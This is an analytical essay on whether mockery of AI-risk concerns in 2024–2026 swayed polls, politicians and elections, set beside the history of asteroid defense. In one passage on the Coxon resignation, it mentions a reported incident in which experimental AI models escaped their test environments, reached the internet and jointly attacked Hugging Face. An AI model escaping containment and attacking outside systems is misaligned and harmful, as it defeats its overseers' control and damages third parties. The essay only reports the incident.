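This sequence is strong evidence that embarrassment did not stop the administration from acting. The administration might still have acted sooner, or gone further, if nobody had laughed. The order described dangerous models as threats to security, the economy and public health, not as a possible cause of extinction. Officials may have chosen those words because talk of extinction sounded silly. They may also have had a legal reason, since the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that the British prime minister,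 Andy Burnham, also spoke of "risks to national security" when he answered a question about AI in Parliament in September 2026.

Lawmakers' private statements would be better evidence of embarrassment than transcripts of what they say in public. The campaign group ControlAI says it has briefed more than 70 British lawmakers about the danger from advanced AI, so dozens of politicians are at least willing to discuss the subject. But those who agree to meet a campaigner are presumably among the least worried about being seen with one, and ControlAI has an interest in reporting that its meetings go well. A researcher could learn more by asking lawmakers whether AI might cause human extinction, with one randomly chosen group answering anonymously and another under their own names. The difference between the groups' answers would show how far publicity deters lawmakers, though some would be afraid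 of donors or party leaders rather than ridicule.

### "Doomer" and the California bill

Labels such as "doomer" became a regular part of the policy fight in 2024, during the debate over California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and opponents called it a bill by and for doomers. The description had some basis, because the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

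The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. These may not have been his real reasons, and companies had lobbied him hard. A year later he signed a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, although critics were still calling people like Wiener's supporters doomers. That bill, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It left out the liability and shutdown provisions that companies had disliked most, and Anthropic endorsed it. So the contents of the bill, and who objected to them, probably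 mattered more than the name-calling.

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a military-industrial complex. "Doomer" alone implies that people are gloomy and mistaken about the future, but Sacks's phrase also implies that they have money, staff and a reason to keep others frightened. If the foot-powder experiments by Barnes and colleagues are a guide to politics, his phrase is the more damaging insult because it questions people's motives as well as their judgment.

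The Trump administration had already decided against regulating AI before Sacks's remark. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. That summer Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December, a few weeks after Sacks's remark, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The timing does not show that the label produced the order, because the administration's allies had sought the same result in the summer. After they failed in the Senate, Trump turned to an executive order, which did not need senators' votes.

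### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. His departure set off that month's mockery. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards clearly but carried on because they thought a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next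 day that Coxon was right. Hubinger gave his own odds of extinction and wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" to align a superintelligence.

People were already nervous after OpenAI's recent report that experimental models had broken out of their testing environments, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers store code and models. Coxon's posts had drawn 173 million views by September 25. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, soon called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the leading companies to slow down together. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

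Musk's endorsement is odd, because a few days earlier he had suggested that the alarm was manufactured. He wrote that "the groundwork for this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been prepared for a long time, and that Coxon had only set it off. A psy op, or psychological operation, is a military term for manipulating what a population believes. Musk may have considered the danger real but thought that somebody was exaggerating it.

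On September 13, during a visit to Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day he published six posts on Truth Social. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) quotes him mocking the idea that robots "will be marching into our Cities" and calling it wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and intelligent president. He called opponents of AI and data centers traitors and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Vance and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, sided with him.

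Around the same time, a Pentagon account posted that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Nolan and Forlini report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, found its ideology "pretty dystopian". Most Americans had probably never heard of effective altruism, so these officials were introducing it to the public as an enemy.

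Trump gave an argument for calling AI safety fears a hoax. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, records him asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant that their request was suspicious. But if the regulation would bankrupt their companies, the leaders have no selfish motive to ask for it, which makes their warnings easier to believe. Other critics said that regulation would protect Anthropic and OpenAI by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. That is a more plausible motive for a hoax, but it contradicts Trump's argument, because the same rules cannot both bankrupt the large companies and secure their dominance.

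### Who was coordinating whom?

Musk made his remark about a psy op in reply to Parker Thayer, a researcher who had looked into how Coxon's posts spread. Thayer called the posts the start of a sophisticated and well-funded public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI. He found that accounts belonging to AI doomers had shared them in the first minutes, when X's algorithm determines how widely they are shown. He also found that some of those doomers belonged to the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies. These networks include Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets part of its money from Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. Both men are investors in Anthropic. Thayer also thought it suspicious that Coxon had come forward so close to the introduction of a radical AI bill.

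The funding matters, and a newspaper that quotes a safety group should mention who pays for it. The funding also shows that Coxon's supporters were not simply unconnected citizens. The early sharing is much weaker evidence of coordination, because people who fear extinction follow one another online and would have passed on a post like Coxon's within minutes even if nobody had asked them to. Messages from before September 8, or a publicist's invoice, would distinguish a planned campaign from spontaneous sharing.

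The same questions apply to the people who attacked Coxon. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups drove much of the reaction. Tyler Johnston is not neutral, because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine kinds. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", some criticized the AI testing organization METR, and some argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

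All nine kinds had long existed, and each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. The accounts that posted most included the industry-linked political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House and the *All-In* podcast, where Sacks has been a host, were also among them.

Johnston's list of names is useful, but his method can't show how much of the backlash these accounts caused. He chose accounts because they were attacking AI safety, so his search could not have shown that such attacks were rare. It also misses people who used other words. He would need to check a sample of posts by hand to know how often the software misclassified them. The jump after September 8 is no better as evidence of planning than the early sharing that impressed Thayer, because so many people were posting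 about AI that week. Johnston acknowledges that commentators with no known industry ties joined in heavily, that some critics on the left also dismiss safety fears as industry hype, and that powerful groups on his own side deserve skepticism too.

Each camp has shown that the other has money and allies, but neither has shown that the other's supporters are insincere. Both accounts can appeal to people who have not investigated the matter.

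### What the public believed

Johnston says the backlash was working "in many ways". Nolan and Forlini suggest instead that alarm about AI seemed to grow after the administration's campaign began. They cite the *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on an online poll of 2,064 adults by the polling company Public First. Of the respondents, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. On that evidence, most people did not believe the accusation of fraud.

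But the interviews took place from September 13 to 15, and Trump posted about the hoax on September 14. Some respondents answered before his posts and the rest within about a day of them, so the poll is closer to a measure of opinion before the posts than after them. It can't show that the hoax label failed or backfired. Public First could learn a little more by comparing people who answered on the 13th with similar people who answered on the 15th, since the date of an interview has little or nothing to do with a respondent's opinion of AI. That comparison would still capture only the first reaction to the posts.

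Earlier polls show that concern was widespread long before the campaign, and that it did not rise steadily:

- In the spring of 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned.
- In late 2024 a smaller YouGov survey, which MarketingProfs describes, put the figure at 36%.
- During 2025 it rose again, as YouGov reported, more than a year before Coxon resigned.
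- In early June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The difference between Jain's 27% and *Politico*'s 63% does not measure the effect of September, because thinking extinction likely is a much stronger view than seeing a moderate risk of it. Jain's other finding may be more revealing, which is that three months before the backlash, most people who expected extinction did not treat it as a political issue. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI became more important to the public in the week after Coxon's resignation than in the whole year before it. If so, the main change that month was that people thought more about AI, and both Coxon and his critics contributed to it.

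Later polls found little sign that the public had adopted Trump's view. On September 30, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in October 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

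Quinnipiac also found that 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, nearly the same share as in March. The warnings and the mockery may have had no effect on this opinion, or they may have pushed it in opposite directions. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Attacking those leaders' honesty may therefore do less to calm people than expected, since someone who believes that dishonest people are building a powerful technology has another reason to fear it.

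### Liberals and conservatives

A national average could hide an effect on the people most likely to listen to Trump. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern by ideology in 2023 and 2026:

| | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 61% | +19 points |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% | 44% | −1 point |

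Researchers often estimate the effect of an event with a difference in differences, which is the change in a group that experienced the event minus the change in a group that did not. If we treat conservatives as the people who heeded the labeling and liberals as the people who ignored it, the estimate is −1 − 19, or −20 points. The labeling would then have kept a fifth of conservatives from becoming concerned.

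That estimate is almost certainly too large. It depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the labeling, but much else happened between 2023 and 2026. A Republican president who opposed regulation replaced a Democratic one, and some of the richest men in technology became his allies. Liberals may have grown more afraid of AI because they distrusted the people in charge of it. They also heard the labels, and some may have taken Trump's contempt as a reason to worry. The comparison also covers more than three years, while the White House's campaign against effective altruism was only weeks old.

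The partisan gap also depends heavily on the question. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the 17% who were almost certain of it were evenly split between the two groups of voters. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans interviewed from September 18 to 21 called the risks of AI very serious. That question did not mention extinction, so the answers may also reflect disputes over jobs, data centers and Trump.

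In the *Politico* poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted to continue it. Before Coxon resigned, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey had found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A label like "effective altruism" could matter if it changed some of these voters' minds, even if the national majority stayed the same, because Republican legislators have to win Republican primaries. To find out whether such labels have this effect, a pollster would need to question the same Republicans before and after they see them, or show them to a randomly chosen half of the Republicans surveyed.

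### Congress and the White House

Federal policy did not visibly change after the labeling began. The administration had opposed regulation since January 2025 and continued to oppose it. Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI, and in mid-September RTL Today described Congress as apparently deadlocked.

The evidence would look the same whether the attacks prevented a law or accomplished nothing. Nolan and Forlini think opponents of regulation attacked effective altruism to discredit wider fears about AI before those fears could lead to legislation. They also give two other reasons for the administration's position, either of which would probably have been enough to make it oppose a slowdown without any ridicule. Officials feared losing ground to China, and they feared that slowing AI down would cause a fall in the stock market, which shares in AI companies had pushed up.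 Stocks did fall on the Monday of Trump's posts, as alarm about AI spread.

Johnston counts the White House's participation as a success for the backlash. It certainly shows that the labels had spread. But a White House that opposes a policy will naturally pick up insults aimed at the policy's supporters, so its use of the labels may be more a result of its position than a cause. Records from Congress would be more useful, for example if they showed that a Republican senator withdrew support from a bill after learning that effective altruists had helped write it, or if they included a staff memo advising against a meeting because of how it would look.

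There is some evidence that the labeling had not yet divided legislators. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. But voting records build up over years, so a scorecard would be slow to reflect a quarrel that began in September.

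### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026, after the president had called AI risk a hoax. The evidence suggests that they won mostly for reasons other than that remark.

AI came up constantly in the campaign, largely through data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican holds on the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line against data centers. In the exit polls, more than half of voters named data centers among their top issues, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). People object to data centers because of their electricity bills, their water supply and the look of their town, and these objections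 don't depend on any view about whether AI could cause human extinction.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is compatible with the exit poll, because voters can call an issue a top concern and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. Suppose 55 of 100 voters name data centers as a major issue, but 53 of those 55 would have voted the same way without it. The exit poll would count 55 voters, but the issue would have changed only two votes. Two votes moving from one candidate to the other would still turn a 51–49 defeat into a 51–49 victory, so a small effect could decide a close race without deciding many races.

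*Newsweek* found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it published its results were AI boosters on its scorecard. Whether this suggests that boosters were more likely to lose depends on how many Republicans in similar districts were also boosters. If 80% were and AI made no difference to who lost, 13 or more of the 15 losers would be boosters about 40% of the time. If 60% were, this would happen about 3% of the time. Even a real pattern would not show that voters punished anyone for ridiculing AI risk, because the scorecard measured positions on AI policy in general, including data centers. Republicans in vulnerable seats were also running with an unpopular president.

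*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes well-funded political groups that favored faster AI development but struggled to turn their spending into victories. In South Carolina, the target of ridicule was a politician backed by the AI industry, rather than people worried about AI risk. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, ran advertisements that called Senator Darlene Graham "Data Center Darline" and presented her as a puppet who cared more about the president's data center than about the cost of living. Graham, who had received $4.5 million from the AI industry, lost. Nobody knows how many votes the nickname changed. Its advantage was that it tied a single politician to bills voters were already paying, whereas critics who mocked "effective altruism" first had to explain the term.

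The new Congress takes office in January 2027. According to Transformer, the election results have made strong AI legislation much more likely. Many of the incoming members owe nothing to the industry's campaign groups. But any bill they pass will go to a president who has publicly called the danger a hoax, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

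## How did asteroid defense get past the giggle factor?

Eddie Bernice Johnson, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, recalled in 2013 that mentioning "killer asteroids" in Congress in the early 1990s could still lead to "giggles and eye-rolling" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2013). By the time she spoke, NASA had been running a formal search for dangerous asteroids for 15 years. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to test how far the impact would push it.

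Asteroid defense found money and supporters while other people were still laughing at it. NASA's asteroid search was already five years old in 2003, when Stefan Michalowski called the giggle factor his side's biggest barrier. Jim Bridenstine was still complaining about it when he ran NASA more than a decade later.

### The vice president's warning

Around 1990, Vice President Dan Quayle told a meeting of aerospace engineers that asteroids might be dangerous. Chapman (1998) recalls in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that columnists and humorists joked about it, and that Quayle was reportedly angry with the aide who had arranged the speech. *Quayle's Greatest Quotes* (1992), a collection of his gaffes, includes his remark that asteroids "which promise material riches can be a threat as well". The remark is correct, but comedians were already making fun of Quayle and might have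 mocked any warning he gave.

Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist, took part in much of the history he describes. In 1988 he and David Morrison of NASA offered a talk on the modern danger of asteroid impacts to a conference about mass extinctions. The organizers turned it down, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of what killed the dinosaurs, but allowed a poster after an appeal. The journal *Science* later declined to send the pair's paper out for review, and Chapman says it never satisfactorily explained why. *Nature* published the paper in 1994. Embarrassment may have played a part in both rejections, but Chapman has no direct evidence of it.

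Other setbacks had nothing to do with ridicule. NASA held its first workshop on the danger of asteroid impacts in 1981, at Snowmass in Colorado, and the participants drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Some people suspected NASA of suppressing it because it discussed using nuclear weapons in space. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Gene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

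The public seems to have been more willing to listen than Washington was. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) describes a survey of 200 Oregon students, only about a quarter of whom had heard of the danger before. After reading seven pages of press articles, they ranked it 14th of 24 risks to Americans, above floods and air travel. They modestly supported searching for asteroids and strongly preferred more research to building defenses. They also generally found the scientists credible, though students who have just read a briefing are not typical voters.

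### From the dinosaurs to a search plan

Astronomers had described the danger long before anyone proposed doing anything about it. Fletcher Watson of Harvard wrote about it in 1941. In the late 1960s, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid called Icarus if it were heading for Earth. Chapman says the study led nowhere.

In 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had struck Earth and caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, then dated to 65 million years ago. At Gubbio in Italy, they had found a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction that was rich in iridium, a metal rare in Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Many paleontologists resisted the idea, but around 1991 geologists recognized a buried crater in Mexico, roughly 200 kilometers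 across, as the likely impact site. The crater made it harder to dismiss a global catastrophe from space as fantasy.

Congress became interested only after a near miss. On March 23, 1989, an asteroid later named Asclepius passed Earth. NASA said in a press release that it would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. The claim made headlines around the world, but Chapman points out that it was wrong, since the asteroid's orbit does not quite cross Earth's. The following year the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the engineers' professional society, cited the near miss in *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990) and lobbied for a better search. George Brown, who soon became chairman of the House science committee, and his staff member Terry Dawson had language added to a NASA bill requesting two studies, one on finding asteroids and one on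 stopping them.

Morrison led the first study, which produced the Spaceguard report of 1992. The report proposed building six telescopes for $50 million and running them for about $10 million a year. Over 25 years, they would find 90% of the asteroids wider than one kilometer whose orbits cross Earth's. The name Spaceguard came from Arthur C. Clarke's science fiction novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, but the proposal was modest. It included no weapons, and it gave Congress a price, a deadline and a way to measure progress.

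NASA did not build the telescopes. According to Chapman, it printed few copies of the report and issued no press release. He says it offered researchers a reported $1.5 million, which had shrunk to less than $500,000 by the time it reached them in 1993, the year Congress canceled the agency's search for alien signals. Chapman partly blames the giggle factor. He also says that Wesley Huntress, the official in charge, thought the asteroid search would compete with the basic research he preferred.

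### One chance in 20,000

Chapman and Morrison's *Nature* paper gave supporters a number they could put beside more familiar dangers. The calculation, which they set out with the psychologist Paul Slovic, needs three estimates:

- *Size*: an asteroid about a mile wide would raise enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. It would release energy equal to some 500,000 megatons of TNT.
- *Frequency*: judging by craters on the Moon and counts of known asteroids, an impact at least this large happens about once in 500,000 years.
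- *Deaths*: it would kill about 1.5 billion people, mostly by starvation. The world then had about 5.5 billion.

A person's chance of dying this way in any one year is the chance of an impact multiplied by the share of people it would kill:

(1 ÷ 500,000) × (1.5 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

Morrison and colleagues round this to one in two million. Over a 70-year life, it comes to about one in 29,000. Smaller impacts, especially those that would cause tsunamis, bring the total to roughly one in 20,000.

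Chapman took a table of such odds to Congress in 1998, in testimony that his employer, the Southwest Research Institute, has posted. These are some of the entries:

| Cause of death | Lifetime chance for an American |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 20,000 |
| Plane crash | 1 in 20,000 |
| Tornado | 1 in 60,000 |
| Bite or sting from a venomous animal | 1 in 100,000 |
| Accident with fireworks | 1 in 1 million |
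| Botulism | 1 in 3 million |

*Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids* reports that a congressman named Cook made this comparison at the hearing, saying that asteroids and plane crashes were equally likely to kill a person.

The figure is less certain than it looks. Nobody knows how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide, and plausible estimates put the lifetime risk anywhere from one in 5,000 to one in 100,000. The death toll is an assumption, since no one has seen how a modern society copes with a year without crops. The average also hides how the deaths are spread over time. Tornadoes kill some Americans nearly every year, whereas asteroids will probably kill nobody for many thousands of years and then perhaps a billion people at once. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, came to think that average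 deaths per year meant little to most people, who would rather know when and where the next impact will be.

Telescopes can show whether an asteroid will hit Earth, because astronomers can predict its path for a century or so once they have measured it well. The designers of the proposed survey expected it to find the asteroids that account for three-quarters of the danger. If it did, and none of them was on course to hit, the lifetime risk would fall from one in 20,000 to one in 80,000 without anyone having to deflect an asteroid.

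The search would also be cheap. By 2004 NASA was spending about $3 million a year on it. At an annual risk of one in two million, asteroids would kill an average of about 150 of some 295 million Americans a year, so the search cost about $20,000 for each expected death. American regulators routinely approve rules that cost millions of dollars for each life they save. The search could not find every asteroid, and it would save nobody from one that could not be deflected, but even if it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would cost far less per life saved than those rules. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro likewise argued in 1994 that refining estimates of the danger was well worth doing because it was "so cheap".

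### Teller's bomb

The second study that Congress had requested badly hurt the subject's reputation. It was a workshop that NASA held in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and championed the Star Wars missile defense program, dominated it. Morrison (2003), who attended, recalls that most of the weapons scientists had prepared talks on how to shoot down asteroids four meters wide. Teller's protégé Lowell Wood claimed in a paper that such objects killed an average of hundreds of people a year. Shoemaker and Morrison explained that asteroids this small burn up in the atmosphere, but the weapons scientists gave their talks anyway. Some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that a four-meter asteroid is about the size of a missile. For the largest asteroids, Teller suggested a bomb a million times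 more powerful than any yet developed.

The organizers kept reporters out, which made reporters curious. The *Wall Street Journal* told readers in a headline to forget the peace dividend because killer asteroids were coming. Chapman says the coverage increased public suspicion that Cold War weapons designers were looking for a new enemy. It also raised doubts about astronomers who wanted telescopes. This was partly ridicule, but it was also a serious accusation about motives, and the accusation against the weapons designers was hard to dismiss. In a 2013 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had studied the Livermore weapons laboratory, said its interest in asteroids was a response to losing its Cold War mission. He added that American interest faded once the laboratories found work maintaining the existing arsenal.

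Sagan also objected that a nation or a madman able to steer asteroids away from Earth could steer one toward it. At a conference in Erice, Sicily, in 1993, Teller argued that scientists needed to practice deflecting real asteroids and comets with nuclear explosives. Nearly everyone else opposed him, including Pete Worden, the Air Force officer who had organized the meeting. They settled on a statement that "many of us" thought building and testing such systems could wait, though Morrison says "many" meant almost everybody except Teller.

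Felicity Mellor, a scholar of science communication, thinks the astronomers were more involved than this suggests. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), she argues that they came to see asteroids through science fiction stories in which technology saves the world, and that these stories drew them toward military solutions. She also argues that by meeting repeatedly with scientists from the Star Wars missile defense program, they helped make weapons in space seem legitimate. In a later paper, she adds that they used risk calculations even where these were misleading.

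The astronomers' own records give Mellor's case some support. They took the name Spaceguard from a novel. The Mises Institute quotes one of them, Tom Gehrels, as saying that during the Cold War he used to hope a dangerous asteroid would turn up and unite America with the Soviet Union. The military connection also helped them, since a program using Air Force telescopes made more than half the world's discoveries of near-Earth asteroids in mid-1998. But the astronomers could have won the weapons scientists' support with much less trouble by agreeing with Wood and Teller, and instead they argued with both of them in front of their colleagues. The search they wanted was useful whether or not anyone built a weapon.

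Nuclear explosives have remained an option for deflecting asteroids. Packer, Kurr and Abelkop (2013), in *The Policy Trajectory of United States Asteroid Deflection Planning*, report that a 2006 NASA study rated them 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives. NASA published 27 pages of the study and at first withheld a 271-page version. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, called nuclear explosives a last resort, but considered them the only method for an asteroid more than about half a kilometer wide found less than ten years before impact. The weapons designers may have been right about such cases, even if they had selfish reasons for their interest in them.

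### Jupiter, and a scare in Massachusetts

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, and people with backyard telescopes could see the black marks they left, some as large as Earth. The images spread worldwide on the new World Wide Web. Before the last fragment had struck, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker chaired the new committee, which thought that better detectors could do much of this work in ten years for about $60 million.

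The demonstration's effect soon wore off. Shoemaker's committee finished almost a year late, after Republicans had taken control of Congress and Dawson had left. NASA sent Congress the plan in August 1995. The plan was good, but NASA recommended against carrying it out because money was short, and Congress held no hearings.

On March 11, 1998, the Minor Planet Center, which collects observations of asteroids, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth in 2028 and might hit it. The message was meant for astronomers who could make more observations, according to EarthSky, but it was on front pages almost at once. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analyzed the existing observations more thoroughly and found that the asteroid had never been a danger. The center withdrew the warning the next day.

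Chapman blames naive astronomers who alerted the press before checking their work. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, were due that summer. An Associated Press reporter pursued what Chapman calls an unfounded theory that the center's director had invented the scare to promote one of them. In July the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the killer asteroid a godsend for government scientists.

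However, the scare also revived interest in Congress. At a hearing that May, members of both parties criticized NASA for neglecting the danger, and NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometer within ten years. In July it announced an office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to manage the work. The false alarm wasn't the only cause, because the goal was already in NASA's strategic plan and a NASA official had called a meeting on how to reach it before anyone had heard of XF11. Still, NASA had done little about the goal until politicians complained in public.

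### Why the odds rise before they fall

Astronomers needed a way to announce uncertain findings without frightening people or looking foolish. In 1999 they adopted the Torino Scale, which Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed. It gives each asteroid a whole number from 0 to 10, based on the probability of an impact in the next hundred years and the energy it would release. An asteroid rated 0 poses no real hazard, and a rating of 1 is routine. Asteroids rated 2 to 4 merit attention from astronomers, those rated 5 to 7 are threatening, and only a certain collision can score 8 or more. The scale's designers reworded it in 2005 because the original description of the lower levels as "meriting concern" had worried people unnecessarily.

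The odds of an impact often rise just before they drop to zero, which is the most confusing feature of these warnings and one the scale cannot remove. Suppose astronomers know an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.27 million kilometers long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide and covers 1% of the line. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers. If Earth is still on it, the chance of a hit is now about 3%, though the asteroid's course has not changed. Observers then shorten the line to 100,000 kilometers. The chance rises to about 13% if Earth is still on the line and drops to zero if it isn't. Until a late stage, the odds can look the same for an asteroid that will miss as for one that will hit.

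Apophis, an asteroid about 300 meters wide, followed this pattern in December 2004. It reached 4 on the Torino Scale, still the highest score ever given, with a 2.7% chance of hitting Earth in 2029. More observations then reduced that chance to zero (South Plains Astronomy, *Near-Earth Objects, History and Detection*, 2021).

Asteroid 2024 YR4 did the same twenty years later. A telescope in Chile found it in December 2024, and it was roughly 60 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city. Its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed 1% in January 2025, which triggered a notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network, and reached 3.1% on February 18. It scored 3 on the Torino Scale. Within a week the chance had fallen to a few thousandths of 1%. The published odds were right at every stage, given the observations available, and about 97 of every 100 asteroids with a 3% chance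 of hitting Earth should miss. Some people may have remembered YR4 as another false alarm like XF11, but in that case astronomers had announced a danger that a proper calculation would have ruled out.

Astronomers have some incentive to exaggerate the danger. Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed people in the United States and Britain and found that those who overestimated the danger were more willing to pay for planetary defense. But respondents also gave planetary defense a larger share of an imaginary disaster budget at the end of the survey, after reading more about it, than at the beginning. They knew that impacts are rare and still gave it about a tenth of the money. This suggests that accurate information can win support too, although respondents were not spending real money.

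### A deadline missed by decades

The first search did well. In 1995 astronomers had found about 7% of the large near-Earth asteroids, according to NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report*. They had found nearly 60% by 2004 and passed 90% around 2010, about two years behind schedule. None of the large asteroids found so far is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020, and to draw up a plan for deflecting one. This target was much harder than the earlier one because smaller asteroids are fainter and far more numerous. NASA replied in 2007 that it did not have the money, and Scientific American's *When the Sky Falls, Where Will NASA Be?* reported an estimate that the work would cost about $1 billion. By then hardly anyone in Congress treated asteroids as a joke, yet Congress did not pay for what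 it had ordered. American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* (2021) found that the survey was still incomplete and that no president had answered a 2008 request to say which agency would be in charge of deflecting an asteroid. Astronomers had found fewer than half of the 140-meter asteroids by 2025, when Space Foundation's *U.S. House Committee on Science Space and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee* (2025) described another hearing on gaps in the country's defenses.

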